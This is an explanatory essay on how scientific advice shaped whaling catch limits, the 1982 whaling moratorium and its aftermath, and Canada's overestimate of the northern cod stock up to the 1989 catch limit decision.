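The table gives all figures in blue whale units. The catches up to 1964/65 are the official ones, and the later ones are Holt's. (For 1964/65 Holt prints 8,429, which is the official catch of the season before.)

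| Season | Scientists' advice | Limit | Reported catch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1962/63 | no figure yet | 15,000 | 11,306 |
| 1963/64 | fin whales well below 2,500; no blue whales or humpbacks; no figure for sei whales | 10,000 | 8,429 |
| 1964/65 | no agreed total; yield of fin whales still 2,500 | none (8,000 voluntary) | 6,986 |
| 1965/66 | about 2,500, unless further cuts became binding | 4,500 | 4,089 |
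| 1966/67 | well below 3,000 | 3,500 | 3,511 |
| 1967/68 | sustainable yield of 3,100 to 3,600 | 3,200 | 2,804 |

Andresen cites the limit set in 1967 as the first below the scientists' estimate of sustainable yield. By Holt's figures, however, it was within the lower part of their range. The limit also left out whales killed by land stations. Early in 1966 a working party had found that stations in the southern hemisphere were taking about 30% of the sustainable yield, so the total catch may still have been too high.

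### Which fleets ran out of whales

The limits could have come down because the advice had improved, or because the fleets could no longer catch more. According to Holdgate, Heazle's book argues a version of the second view, that economics always prevails when it conflicts with science. Andresen sees a growing willingness to follow the scientists from the mid-1960s, though he also notes that few whaling countries were left by the end of the decade.

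Much of the change in the industry came through the quota agreement that the five countries finally signed, outside the Commission, in June 1962. It gave Japan 41% of any catch limit, Norway 28%, the Soviet Union 20%, the Netherlands 6% and Britain 5%. A country that sold a factory ship could sell part of its quota with it. Britain sold its last expedition to Japan in 1963 and the Netherlands did the same in 1964, which raised Japan's share to 52%.

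Japan wanted the quotas more than the ships. Its government kept Japanese companies from sending more expeditions, and they commonly scrapped the vessels they bought or put them to other uses. A company with an old ship and few whales to catch could therefore get a good price for leaving. The remaining countries gained a larger share of each catch limit, which made a lower total easier to accept.

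The official statistics for two seasons show which countries were falling short, again in blue whale units:

| Country | Quota 1963/64 | Catch | Quota 1964/65 | Catch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | 4,600 | 4,600 | 4,160 | 4,125 |
| Soviet Union | 2,000 | 2,001 | 1,600 | 1,588 |
| Norway | 2,800 | 1,485 | 2,240 | 1,273 |
| Netherlands | 600 | 343 | – | – |

Norway and the Netherlands account for the whole shortfall of 1963/64. The Japanese and Soviet ships stopped as they reached their quotas, most of them before the season closed, while the Norwegians hunted to the last day. In 1964/65 the fleets kept up their catch by turning to sei whales. They killed 19,874, up from 8,286 the year before, and sei whales made up nearly half of the season's units. Oryx put the sei whale catch at about a third of the Antarctic stock.

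Exhaustion explains the first two reductions fairly well. The limit of 10,000 was 12% below the previous season's catch, and the voluntary limit of 8,000 was only 5% below it. But the 1965 limit of 4,500 was 36% below what the fleets had just taken. The Japanese ships finished early again in 1965/66, which suggests that the limit stopped fleets that could have kept whaling.

The scientists' figures probably mattered most at this point. In 1958 the governments that wanted a lower limit had no number to defend, but by 1964 they had one, and they let the Commission go without a limit rather than vote for one far above it. The whaling countries still accepted the deep cut only after Britain and the Netherlands had sold out of the industry and Norway's catch had collapsed. The scientists' advice on how far to cut had been available for two years before those countries came close to following it.

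### The Soviet returns

Soviet catch returns were false, so the near-exact match between the Soviet catch and its quota two years running is weak evidence of anything. According to Holt, the factory ship *Slava* over-reported its catch during the season, so the fleets' combined total seemed to reach the limit early and the season closed. Its boats kept hunting when the others had presumably stopped, and after the season it reported fewer whales than it had taken. Later Soviet ships also under-reported, and they killed large numbers of pygmy blue whales and of southern right whales, which the convention had long protected.

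Oryx wrote in 1965 that most whaling statistics appeared "to be doctored in one way or another". It said this was probably why the Soviet Union had not agreed to a plan for the whaling countries to put observers on one another's ships, and that the lack of observers was one reason Japan insisted on a high limit. The five countries had settled the terms of the plan in 1963, but observers did not sail until 1972/73.

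False catch reports affected each step of the calculations. Soviet catcher boats reported about 29 units each in 1963/64, while Japanese boats reported 59. The Commission's scientists had attributed low Soviet catch rates to inefficiency. Assessors can adjust for crews that are always inefficient, but not for a gap in reported catches that changes with the number of whales the crews hide.

Unreported catches also distort the estimate of stock size. In the invented example above, a stock fell by 20% after a net loss of 30,000 whales, so scientists would estimate that it began at 150,000. If the fleets had hidden another 10,000 kills, the true figure would have been 200,000. For a protected species, scientists who assume that hunting has stopped will overestimate the stock, because they will forecast a recovery that secret hunting prevents.

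In 1995, Russian scientists published corrected records for 1947 to 1972 in Moscow, after checking them against notes that scientists and inspectors had made aboard the ships. Some of the notes no longer exist, so the records have gaps. Holt does not say how much of the Committee's error came from the false data, but he now calls its 1963 analyses "wildly over-optimistic". Blue, fin and sei whales were all scarcer than the scientists believed, so the Commission might have allowed too large a catch even if it had followed their advice at once.

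### The last limits in blue whale units

In 1968 the Commission kept the limit at 3,200 units, close to the scientists' estimate of what fin and sei whales could sustain. The next three limits were higher than most of the scientists' estimates supported. The majority's estimates for the two species add up to at most 2,480 units for 1969/70, about 2,180 for 1970/71 and 1,930 for 1971/72, but the Commission set limits of 2,700, 2,700 and 2,300. The last two were 24% and 19% above the majority's estimates. The Japanese members' estimates for fin whales were well above the rest and would have allowed those two limits.

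Reported catches were below the limits, at about 2,470 units in each of the three seasons from 1968/69 to 1970/71. Judging by the national figures, the shortfall seems to have arisen because Norway kept claiming a share, 9% of the limit in 1969/70 and 1970/71, but hardly used it. Japan and the Soviet Union caught roughly their full shares. Holdgate gives a different reason for later shortfalls, saying that by 1973 the reduced fleets could not catch their quotas.

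By then the blue whale unit no longer covered much of the hunt. In 1971/72 Japan sent an extra expedition that killed more than 3,000 minke whales, a small species that did not count towards the limit. The Commission had agreed in principle in 1971 to set limits by species, after a similar arrangement worked in the North Pacific. In 1972 it abolished the unit and set separate limits for fin, sei, minke and sperm whales from the 1972/73 season, about twenty years after its scientists first asked for limits by species.

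## Did the 1982 whaling moratorium follow scientific advice?

In 1972, a United Nations environment conference in Stockholm called for a ten-year moratorium on all commercial whaling. The International Whaling Commission's Scientific Committee agreed by consensus that science could not justify a blanket moratorium, according to Goodman's *Evolution of the IWC Scientific Committee* (2017). Goodman works for a whale research institute in Tokyo and has belonged to Japan's delegation since 1998, but on this point he relies on the Committee's own report, printed in 1973.

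In 1974, partly to answer the Stockholm call, the Commission adopted the New Management Procedure, under which it would treat each stock according to its condition. The procedure took effect in 1975, according to *International Management of Whales and Whaling* (1993) by Gambell, who worked for the Commission.

### Three classes of stock

The procedure starts from a stock's highest sustainable yield, called the maximum sustainable yield (MSY). For the invented stock used earlier, in waters with room for 200,000 whales, the MSY is 5,000 a year, at a stock size of 100,000. On the Scientific Committee's advice, the Commission would put every real stock into one of three classes:

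- An initial management stock is more than 20% above the size that gives the MSY (in the example, over 120,000 whales). Whalers may take up to 90% of the MSY, which brings the stock down towards that size.
- A sustained management stock is between 20% above and 10% below it (90,000 to 120,000 whales). The limit is again 90% of the MSY, but it falls by a tenth for every 1% that the stock is short of the MSY size.
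- A protection stock is more than 10% below it (under 90,000 whales). Nobody may hunt it commercially.

The full wording is in the International Whaling Commission's *International Convention for the Regulation of Whaling, 1946 Schedule* (2018), the detailed rules attached to the treaty.

In the example, the limit falls from 4,500 whales at a stock of 100,000 to 2,250 at 95,000 and zero at 90,000. By the logistic formula, a stock of 90,000 could still replace a catch of 4,950. The Commission was therefore giving up substantial catches to make depleted stocks recover faster. Over the previous decade, it had struggled to lower its limits even to the sustainable yield.

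The steep drop between 100,000 and 90,000 was also the procedure's weakness. A 10% error in the count could make the difference between a full limit and none, and nobody could count whales that accurately. The scientists also had to estimate how large each stock had been before whaling and at what size its yield would peak. Gambell writes that their estimates changed from year to year, so catch limits often swung widely, especially for stocks near the MSY size.

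False Soviet catch reports distorted estimates of the original size of whale populations, which depended on past catches. The International Whaling Commission's *Resolution 1994-5* (1994) acknowledges the under-reporting, but the fraud became known too late to influence the 1982 decision.

The procedure had fallback rules for stocks that the scientists knew little about. A stock that had stayed stable for a long time under steady catches counted as a sustained management stock unless there was positive evidence against this. The treaty documents collected by the University of Oregon show that the Commission listed several North Atlantic stocks in that class for 1977 only provisionally, until it had enough information to classify them. For an initial management stock, the yearly catch could not exceed 5% of the original huntable stock without evidence that more was safe. If all the whales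 in the invented stock were huntable, 5% would be 10,000 a year, or twice its MSY. This ceiling would have protected such a slow-breeding stock poorly if nobody knew its MSY.

By the early 1980s, the Scientific Committee could agree on a classification or catch limit for almost none of the stocks that whalers were still allowed to hunt.

### The vote and the sanctions

Between 1972 and 1982, member governments proposed a moratorium 29 times. The Commission rejected all but one of these proposals, which passed in July 1982 by 25 votes to 7, with 5 abstentions. It needed three-quarters of the votes cast, or 24 of 32.

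The moratorium set all commercial catch limits at zero, starting with the 1985/86 season in the open ocean and the 1986 season on the coasts. The Commission also agreed to keep the zero limits under review "based upon the best scientific advice", assess their effects on whale stocks by 1990, and then consider other limits. By 1982 it had already barred factory ships from hunting any whales except minkes and had set nearly all sperm whale limits at zero. The moratorium therefore mainly affected minke whaling and some hunts from land stations.

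The Commission had about 15 members for its first three decades. Andresen counts 23 in 1979, 32 in 1981 and 41 in 1983. The first newcomers were whaling countries that joined under American pressure, but most of the later ones had no whaling tradition. Andresen attributes their joining to lobbying by environmental organisations that needed a three-quarters majority. As evidence, he notes that by the end of the 1980s thirteen of the new members had failed to pay their fees, and that many had lost their right to vote. The unpaid fees suggest that managing whales mattered little to these governments, but they do not show who persuaded them to join.

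Japan, Norway, Peru and the Soviet Union lodged objections, so the moratorium did not bind them. Peru withdrew its objection in 1983, but Norway and Russia have kept theirs.

Japan withdrew its objection to the moratorium in stages in 1987 and 1988, under American pressure. The Packwood–Magnuson and Pelly amendments allowed the United States to halve a country's fishing allocation in American waters or ban its fish products if the country undermined an international conservation agreement. In 1984 the American and Japanese governments agreed that the United States would not apply these sanctions for three years and would tolerate a catch of 400 sperm whales in the next two seasons. In return, Japan would withdraw its objections to the moratorium and to an earlier ban on sperm whaling. Andresen calls the deal "horse-trading" that left little room for scientific recommendations, and he thinks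 the American position on whaling mattered more than the Commission's.

The United States' threat to cut foreign fleets' fishing allocations weakened when it stopped letting those fleets fish in its waters. Norway resumed commercial whaling in 1993 under its earlier objection to the moratorium.

### The scientific case for zero

The treaty required the Commission to base its limits on scientific findings. Goodman says the Scientific Committee never advised that a moratorium was necessary for conservation. At a special meeting of the Commission in 1982, FAO, the United Nations food agency, said "there seems to be no scientific justification for a global moratorium". FAO thought a ban might be justified on aesthetic or moral grounds, but that such grounds lay outside the Commission's remit. It also argued that carefully monitored hunting was the best and perhaps only way to find out how large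 a catch a stock could sustain.

FAO had reason to favour whaling because it was concerned with food supply, but it had also publicly criticised the high catch limits of the 1960s. Switzerland, which had no whaling industry to protect, declined to support the moratorium because it did not think the scientific findings fully justified it.

Sidney Holt, who had helped calculate the sustainable catches of the 1960s, took the opposite view. He argued that a moratorium would let the Commission get down to "real science", and that nobody could study the social relations of whales while whalers were killing them. Other scientists who supported the ban argued that because nobody knew the size of the stocks, the whales should have the benefit of the doubt, which the whaling governments had given to the industry in the 1950s.

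If a catch limit is far too high, the stock may need decades to recover, whereas whales spared by an unnecessary ban can still breed, and whalers can catch some of them later. But whaling towns lose income in the meantime, and scientists cannot calculate how much of that loss is worth accepting for a given reduction in risk.

Under the 1974 rules, whaling on an initial management stock was not supposed to begin until the Scientific Committee had a satisfactory estimate of its size. If the Commission had applied the same condition to stocks already being hunted, it could have justified a zero limit wherever the Committee could not agree on an estimate. This is the best scientific argument for the moratorium. But the condition would have applied to each stock separately, and each ban would have ended once the Committee had a satisfactory estimate.

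Andresen concludes that the motive for the moratorium was mainly political. He warns that he is at greater risk of bias because he comes from Norway, which strongly opposed the decision. Holt was not neutral either, since he had close ties to the environmental movement. Andresen says Holt informally led five or six scientists on the Committee who shared his views. The Committee split largely along national lines, with scientists from the whaling countries opposing the ban and most of the others supporting it.

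Gambell gives more weight to the science, calling the Committee's failure to agree on catch limits an important factor in the decision. The International Whaling Commission's web page *The 'moratorium'* also mentions scientific uncertainty, alongside differing attitudes to whether whaling was acceptable. These accounts are compatible with Andresen's. The scientists' disagreement left the Commission without usable catch limits, and a new majority that mostly opposed whaling set the limits at zero.

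The Commission's treatment of the bowhead whale in the same years also suggests that it did not base its decisions on science alone. Alaskan Inuit hunted this Arctic species for food. In 1977 scientists estimated that 600 to 2,000 bowheads were left off Alaska, down from at least 11,700 before commercial whaling. The Scientific Committee saw a clear case for suspending the hunt, and the Commission banned it. The hunters then organised and went to court. The United States, which would later threaten Japan with sanctions, asked the Commission to allow some catches. A panel of experts found that, on biological grounds alone, nobody should hunt the stock, but that a ban would seriously harm the culture of the whaling villages. The Commission allowed a restricted hunt. According to Gambell, it gave more weight to the communities' dependence on the hunt than to the state of the stock.

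### The Revised Management Procedure

In its 1982 decision, the International Whaling Commission promised a review once the scientists knew more. To prepare for it, scientists working alone or in pairs designed five new ways to calculate catch limits. They tested these in computer simulations of imaginary whale stocks. The testers knew each stock's true size, but the catch limits were calculated only from error-prone surveys of it. In 1991 the Scientific Committee recommended Justin Cooke's method, with a minority dissenting.

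Cooke's method, a harvest control rule, needs only counts of living whales from survey ships and the record of past catches. A simple population model uses these data to estimate the stock's present size, its original size and the largest share of the stock that whalers could take each year indefinitely. Because the method needs no other data, it weakens FAO's argument that scientists needed continued hunting to find out how much hunting a stock could sustain.

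The limit is zero if the stock is below half its original size. Above that, the share that whalers may take rises in a straight line, reaching one and a half times the highest sustainable share for a stock that nobody has hunted. In the invented stock, the highest sustainable share is 5% (5,000 out of 100,000). If the scientists knew its size exactly, the limit would be:

| Whales alive | Share allowed | Catch limit | Natural growth |
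|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 0% | 0 | 5,000 |
| 120,000 | 1.5% | 1,800 | 4,800 |
| 130,000 | 2.25% | 2,925 | 4,550 |
| 140,000 | 3% | 4,200 | 4,200 |

The stock would settle at 140,000, or 70% of its original size. If the scientists then lowered their estimate to 130,000, the limit would fall by about 30%. Under the old procedure, an error of similar size could end the hunt.

Because the real numbers are uncertain, the method calculates a range of possible limits and uses the middle one. If nobody surveys the stock for more than ten years, the limit shrinks each year until it reaches zero, which gives whaling countries a reason to keep counting. The Commission made the method more cautious by raising the cut-off from 50% to 54% of the stock's original size. It also set a target for the typical stock to be at 72% of its original size after a century.

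In 1993 the Commission nevertheless declined to adopt the finished version, and the Scientific Committee's chairman, Philip Hammond, resigned in protest. The Commission accepted the procedure in 1994 but has never used it to set a commercial catch limit.

Tore Schweder, the Norwegian statistician who accused the Dutch scientists of inflating uncertainty in the 1950s, makes a similar charge about this period. In *Protecting whales by distorting uncertainty*, he says that a minority on the Committee blocked consensus on the revised procedure and so helped to prolong the ban. He considers this mismanagement too, because it weakens the role of science and may leave whales exposed if public sympathy for them fades. His comparison is weaker on the consequences, since the delay of the 1950s depleted the fin whale, while the later one deprived whalers of a catch.

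The Commission said it was waiting because it wanted an inspection and observation scheme in place before it allowed any commercial catch. This was a reasonable demand after the Soviet frauds, since the procedure relies on accurate catch records. But the negotiations also came to include DNA registers, animal welfare and cost sharing, and some governments objected to any link between completing the scheme and ending the ban. In 2005 Japan proposed a complete scheme that would have lifted the moratorium, but it was defeated by 29 votes to 23. In 2006 the working group reported an impasse and could not recommend any further joint work.

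Meanwhile the Commission restricted what its scientists could advise on. In 1996 it agreed that the Committee should spend no more time on the three stock classes, although they remained the legal basis for catch limits (International Whaling Commission, *Annual Report 1998*, 1998). This made practical sense because the revised procedure had no such classes. A 1997 resolution went further, telling the Committee not to consider Southern Hemisphere minke whales when applying the revised procedure unless the Commission asked it to. The Commission could therefore avoid receiving an awkward figure that it would have to reject.

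In 2010 negotiators proposed a compromise in which whaling countries would accept small legal quotas and kill fewer whales than they already were. Campaigners on both sides opposed it, and it failed. Hurd argues in *Almost Saving Whales* that the opponents of whaling cared more about keeping commercial hunting illegal than about how many whales were killed. A better estimate of the sustainable catch could not settle such a dispute.

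### Japan leaves

Japan had continued to kill whales under a treaty clause that lets governments issue permits for research. At its September 2018 meeting in Florianópolis, Brazil, the Commission renewed the limits for aboriginal hunts and left commercial limits at zero. Japan announced in December that it would withdraw, and left on 30 June 2019. It stopped hunting in the Antarctic and resumed commercial whaling in its own waters. Its government said it would calculate its catch limits by the method the Commission had adopted.

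The Scientific Committee still estimates whale numbers, but mainly to identify threats other than whaling. At its 2026 meeting in Bled, Slovenia, it made recommendations on ship strikes, fishing nets and oil exploration, according to *The evolution of the International Whaling Commission* (Parsons 2026), a blog post that welcomes this change. The three-quarters majority rule remains in force, and neither side has enough votes to meet it. The rule now protects the zero catch limits, as it once protected high ones, and a minority of governments has repeatedly used it to block a whale sanctuary in the South Atlantic.

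## How did Canada's scientists come to overestimate northern cod?

In the 1950s, the whaling governments disregarded scientists who were broadly right. Canada's government mostly followed its scientists' advice on northern cod until 1988, but the scientists overestimated the stock by about two-thirds.

*The Northern Cod Crisis* (Emery, 1992), a background paper for Canada's parliament, reports that boats caught an average of about 250,000 tonnes of northern cod a year in the century before 1950, without obvious harm to the stock. Then European factory trawlers arrived, and the catch peaked at about 800,000 tonnes in 1968. Foreign fleets took some 690,000 tonnes of that, with Portugal and Spain each catching more than Canada.

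In 1974, one of the ineffective early limits allowed boats to catch 657,000 tonnes, but they caught about 372,000. Fishing mortality was close to 1.0, which means the boats were catching about 58% of the full-sized cod every year. By 1978 the catch had fallen to about 140,000 tonnes.

On 1 January 1977 Canada claimed a fishing zone of 200 nautical miles, which held on average 95 to 97% of the northern cod stock. Canada cut the foreign fleets' share, and catches began to recover. Companies borrowed heavily to buy boats and build processing plants. In 1982 a federal task force under Michael Kirby forecast that Canada's northern cod quota would reach 400,000 tonnes by 1987. According to Chisholm, who studied how weak fisheries science contributed to the collapse, the actual 1987 quota was 246,500 tonnes.

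In the House of Commons Standing Committee on Fisheries and Oceans' *Evidence* (2005), Glenn Blackwood, a marine biologist who worked for the Newfoundland government in the 1980s, recalls conferences in those years on how to share out the coming wealth. At the meetings he attended, officials spent most of their time on how to get a bigger share and very little on the state of the stock. A scientist who said the stock was in good shape was considered "a good scientist", while those with worse news got less respect.

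In 1983 the assessors concluded that the spawning biomass had reached its rebuilding target, so they raised the advised fishing rate to F0.1.

### How the assessors chose a stock size

The assessors worked backwards from the catches to estimate the size of the stock. To start the calculation, they had to assume how heavily the boats had fished in the latest year, because they could not work this out from the catch record. A catch of 240,000 tonnes, typical of the mid-1980s, is 16% of a stock of 1.5 million tonnes but about 27% of a stock of 0.9 million. Catching 16% matches the F0.1 target, while 27% is far above it.

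To choose between such possibilities, the assessors compared the calculation with other evidence. From 1980 they worked roughly as follows:

1. They collected the trawlers' catches per hour and adjusted them for differences in country, gear, month and fishing area. This gave one catch rate for each year.
2. They assumed a value for fishing mortality in the latest year and calculated the stock's size in every earlier year from it.
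3. They checked whether the calculated stock had risen and fallen in step with the catch rates.
4. They repeated the calculation with other values and chose the one that seemed to fit best.

The assessors used three tests of a good fit: the calculated stock should correlate closely with the catch rates, the remaining errors should show no pattern in recent years, and a stock of zero should correspond to a catch rate of about zero. Baird and colleagues, government scientists who worked on the assessments, write that the three tests favoured different values in nearly every case. The choice was therefore partly subjective, and the assessors did not always apply the same test every year.

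The method also had few data points to show which assumed value was right, because the value changed the results mainly for the last few years, which mattered most.

The assessors could make the same comparison with the research vessels' autumn survey instead of the trawlers' catch rates. The survey always gave a lower estimate of the stock, and the assessors usually settled on a figure about midway between the two. Baird and colleagues concede that they had no justification for giving either set of data more weight.

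The survey gave the lower figure every time, so at least one of the two measures was probably wrong in the same direction each year. Taking the midpoint cancels some random error, but it does not remove a consistent error in one measure. If the survey was correct and the catch rates overstated the stock by 600,000 tonnes, the midpoint would be 300,000 tonnes too high, no matter how many years were averaged.

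### Why the trawlers' catch rates stayed high

A trawler's catch per hour shows how dense the cod are where it fishes. The offshore fleet fished mostly in winter, when cod gather in dense shoals before and during spawning.

Suppose a stock forms ten equal shoals, and a trawler catches three tonnes an hour in any of them. If half the cod disappear and the rest form five shoals of the same density, a crew that finds a shoal still catches three tonnes an hour. A research vessel that tows its net at 100 points across the whole area might hit a shoal ten times before the decline and about five times after it, so its average catch halves. The trawlers' catch rate drops noticeably only when crews have to search much longer, and sonar shortens the search. Blackwood borrows a comparison from Leslie Harris, who led a later review of the assessments. Someone dipping a cup into a barrel brings up a full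 cup every time until the barrel is nearly empty.

Catch per catcher-day had shown the fin whale's decline in the Antarctic, where a boat had to find and chase each whale separately. A similar measure was far less sensitive to a decline in cod, which nets take by the tonne from shoals.

The crews were also getting better at fishing. The catch rate more than tripled between 1978 and 1985, but by Baird and colleagues' later estimate, the stock grew only about 2.5 times between its low point in the mid-1970s and 1984. They attribute part of the rise in the catch rate to changes in the fleet's efficiency in the early years. Because of these changes, the assessors dropped the catch rates for 1978 to 1982 from the calculation in 1990.

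The older catch rates also hinted at the overestimate. Baird and Bishop (1986) reported in *Assessment of the Cod Stock in NAFO Divisions 2J+3KL* that the 1985 rate was about the same as in the early 1960s. Yet later estimates cited by Emery put the spawning biomass at 1.6 million tonnes around 1962 and only about 400,000 tonnes in 1988. The comparison is rough, because the early catch rates came from different fleets and the two series overlapped for only two years. The assessors eventually stopped using the data from before 1978, which they considered unreliable.

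### The 1986 survey

The research survey began covering the two northern divisions, 2J and 3K, every autumn only in 1978. In 1985 it found less cod in 2J than in any earlier year, and its estimate for 3K fell to almost half the previous year's.

In their 1986 assessment, Baird and Bishop suggested that cold water might have caused the cod's decline in the survey. At depths of less than 300 metres, the bottom was colder than in any earlier survey, so some of the cod might have left the area or risen out of the net's reach. Several lightly fished flatfish species had also declined in the survey, which is hard to explain by overfishing. Other surveys were inconclusive. In division 3L, farther south, the winter estimate fell from 320,000 tonnes in 1985 to 50,000 in 1986, but the spring estimate stayed close to its record high.

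Then the autumn survey of 1986 found far more cod than any before it. The assessors knew that the stock could not have grown that much in a year. But they already suspected that cold water had made the 1984 and 1985 results too low, so they could explain much of the jump as a return to normal. The new result also nearly closed a years-long gap between the survey and the trawlers' catch rates, so each seemed to confirm the other. The catch rate had slipped a little in 1986, but the assessors took this for a harmless dip like one in 1982.

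The 1986 survey strongly influenced the next assessment, *Assessment of the cod stock in NAFO divisions 2J+3KL* (Baird and Bishop, 1987). That paper estimated that there were about 1.5 million tonnes of cod aged four and over in 1986, up from 280,000 in 1976. It put fishing mortality at 0.21, almost exactly on target.

In autumn 1988 the assessors began using ADAPT, a computer method that relied less on their judgement. By early 1989, with two more years of data, they could see that the 1984 and 1985 surveys had been too low, as they had suspected, and that the 1986 survey had been much too high. They had found a physical reason to doubt the two low results but had no comparable explanation for the high one, which they had allowed to count heavily in the estimate.

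The newer assessments cut the estimated weight of all cod aged four and over in 1986 to about 60% of the earlier figure, or roughly 0.9 million tonnes. (Emery says two-thirds, which would be a million.) Either figure is below the 1.2 million tonnes that the assessors had wanted as a minimum for the spawning fish alone.

Boats had landed about 251,000 tonnes that year, which was 17% of the assessors' 1987 estimate of the stock but 28% of their later estimate. *Independent Review of the State of the Northern Cod Stock* (Harris, 1990) reports that fishing mortality since 1977 had been at least double the intended rate. By the formula given earlier, doubling the rate from 0.20 to 0.40 raises the share of fish caught each year from 16% to about 30%.

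The stock had still grown until 1984 because many young cod survived in those years. In the 1987 assessment, fish born from 1980 to 1982 made up about 80% of the stock by weight. Only about 150 million fish from each of the next two years survived to age three, compared with an average of around 300 million, according to *Northern Cod*, a summary by the American ocean research programme U.S. GLOBEC. Even with a correct estimate for 1986, assessors would therefore have forecast the following years poorly if they had expected average numbers of young fish.

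### What the inshore fishermen saw

Inshore fishermen worked from small boats with traps, gillnets and lines, mainly in summer, when the cod came to the coast to feed. Emery's figures, in thousands of tonnes, show how their catches diverged from those offshore:

| Year | Limit | Inshore catch | Offshore catch | Total catch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1982 | 230 | 113 | 117 | 230 |
| 1983 | 260 | 106 | 126 | 232 |
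| 1984 | 266 | 98 | 135 | 232 |
| 1985 | 266 | 80 | 151 | 231 |
| 1986 | 266 | 72 | 179 | 251 |
| 1987 | 256 | 79 | 156 | 235 |
| 1988 | 266 | 101 | 168 | 269 |

The inshore catch fell by 36% between 1982 and 1986, while the offshore catch rose by 53%. The inshore boats could not fill their allowance of 115,000 tonnes. Fishermen blamed the trawlers for taking the cod before they reached the coast. Officials and scientists mentioned cold water and, in some places, fewer people fishing. "We spent a lot of time explaining away why the fish weren't coming inshore", Blackwood told the committee.

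The assessors looked for a measure of inshore fishing effort. For their 1986 assessment, Baird and Bishop tried the slips that fish plants filled in when they bought a fisherman's catch. The catch per slip had stayed mostly stable from 1984 to 1985, although the total inshore catch fell by 20,000 tonnes. But Baird and Bishop pointed out that the slips did not record how much gear a fisherman had used. A crew that set twice as many nets to catch the same amount of cod would have looked as successful as before.

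Many crews were working harder to catch fish. In *Temporal changes in harvesting dynamics of Canadian inshore fisheries*, fishermen reported that their catch rates fell by 40% in traps and 75% in gillnets between 1980 and 1991. They had switched to larger traps and smaller meshes and left their nets in the water longer. These reports extend three years past 1988, so some of the decline may have come too late to inform the earlier assessments.

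The total inshore catch was a poor warning signal by itself. It recovered to 101,000 tonnes in 1988 and reached 113,000 in 1990, as much as in 1982, although the fishery closed two years later. A scientist who relied on it would have worried in 1986 and relaxed in 1990. Catches per net or trap would have been more useful, but nobody was collecting them systematically. Today a separate inshore survey, which began in 1995, feeds directly into the stock calculation, according to DFO's *NAFO Divisions 2J3KL Northern Cod (Gadus morhua) Stock Assessment to 2025* (2025). (DFO is the Department of Fisheries and Oceans.)

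### Two outside reviews

In 1986 the Newfoundland Inshore Fisheries Association commissioned a critique of the official assessments from Derek Keats and two other biologists at Memorial University. They argued that the Department had overestimated the stock and underestimated how heavily the fleets were fishing it. Later assessments confirmed both points. But the critique was easier to dismiss at the time because it was commissioned by one side in a dispute over who should get the fish.

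Some government scientists were uneasy too. Jake Rice, who had joined the Department in 1982, told Sustainable Fisheries UW that the first warnings came in the 1985 and 1986 assessments, when trends moved in an unexpected direction that nobody could explain. The inshore failures had become a political issue, and the government appointed a review team under Lee Alverson, an American fisheries consultant.

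Alverson's group, the Task Group on Newfoundland Inshore Fisheries, reported in 1987. According to Emery, the later estimate of the stock was about two-thirds as large as either the group's or the official one. A review from outside the Department had therefore missed most of the error. The group presumably had to rely on much the same catch rates and surveys as the Department, including the misleading 1986 survey. Alverson later served on the Harris panel, which had two more years of data and the new method.

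Harris blames the scientists as well as the data. He says they were "lulled by false data signals" and somewhat overconfident, and did not properly acknowledge the risk of basing advice on such short records. He thinks a strong commitment to the idea that the F0.1 policy was working may have kept them from treating the inshore fishermen's doubts as a warning. He also criticises the Department's peer review, though he grants that longer records were not available and that the scientists had to cope with misreported catches.

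Taylor (1995), in *The Collapse of the Northern Cod Fishery*, cites research that found that officials tended to choose the most optimistic scenario, that communication within the research organisation was poor, and that outside critics were met defensively. He also reports a more serious accusation, that political and industrial interests may have pressed the scientists into optimistic projections, which would mean the advice was softened before it was given.

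The technical mistakes are enough to explain an error of this size, and Blackwood, who attended many of the meetings, says the participants honestly thought the stock was larger. But the assessors chose among several defensible values each year, so a general wish for good news could have influenced them without anyone giving an order or altering a figure.

### The advice for 1988

Published accounts give different figures for the F0.1 catch that the scientists calculated for 1988. The 1987 assessment by Baird and Bishop gives 293,000 tonnes. The later history by Baird and colleagues gives about 290,000 in its main text but 266,000 in its abstract. The government set the 1988 limit at 266,000 tonnes, so the abstract probably gives the limit by mistake.

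The figure of 293,000 tonnes is more than 16% of 1.5 million tonnes because it was a forecast for two years later. The assessors presumably expected the large year-classes of 1980 to 1982 to weigh more by then.

The government set the 1988 limit 27,000 tonnes below the F0.1 catch that scientists had calculated in 1987, so following their calculation exactly would have allowed more fishing. If the F0.1 catch were reduced in proportion to the later, lower estimate of the stock, it would have been about 176,000 tonnes, or 90,000 below the limit.

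## Why was the northern cod limit not cut to the advised level?

In January 1989 Canada's fisheries scientists told the government that the northern cod catch had to fall by about half to meet the official target. They advised a limit of 125,000 tonnes for 1989, after advising 293,000 for 1988. The fisheries minister, Tom Siddon, lowered the limit from 266,000 tonnes to 235,000, a cut of 31,000 instead of the 141,000 that the advice implied.

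The table shows the catch limits, in thousands of tonnes, until the fishery closed in July 1992. The limits and catches come from Emery. The advised level is the catch that would have met the F0.1 target, about 16% of the fishable stock a year.

| Year | Catch at F0.1 | Limit | Catch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1988 | 293 | 266 | 269 |
| 1989 | 125 | 235 | 253 |
| 1990 | 125 | 199 | 219 |
| 1991 | 100 | 190 | 150 to 171 |
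| 1992 | 50 | 185, then 120 | closed 2 July |

The advice for 1990 is the least certain entry because Trevor Taylor's *Will Northern Cod's Past Also Be Its Future?* (2019) gives the figure without a source. The 1991 catch is shown as a range because Canadian patrols counted about 21,000 tonnes more offshore than the fleets officially reported. The 1992 figure of 50,000 tonnes came only in June, when most of the year's offshore fishing was over.

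### The decision of February 1989

The scientists calculated that a catch of 235,000 tonnes would leave the total weight of cod about the same at the end of the year as at the start. A catch of 125,000 tonnes would therefore have left about 110,000 tonnes more in the sea, increasing the stock by about a tenth from their estimate of around a million tonnes.

Emery records that on 8 February Siddon announced a provisional limit that would "minimize job losses and maintain the stock close to its present size". He did not dispute the scientists' figure or claim that his limit met the target.

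A large cut threatened jobs. Trevor Taylor, a cod fisherman who later worked for the fishermen's union, met its president, Richard Cashin, at Ottawa airport that month. Cashin had brought a delegation to warn the minister about the effects of a large cut. Taylor thinks it would have put a couple of thousand plant workers and trawlermen out of work, tied up much of the two main companies' fleets and closed fish plants in several towns.

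From 1988, the department's "50% rule" allowed managers to phase in a large change by setting the next limit halfway between the current one and the F0.1 catch. William Doubleday, the department's director general of science, explained the rule to the House of Commons Standing Committee on Fisheries and Oceans in 1997. The rule would have given a 1989 limit of 195,500 tonnes, almost 40,000 tonnes below the one Siddon set.

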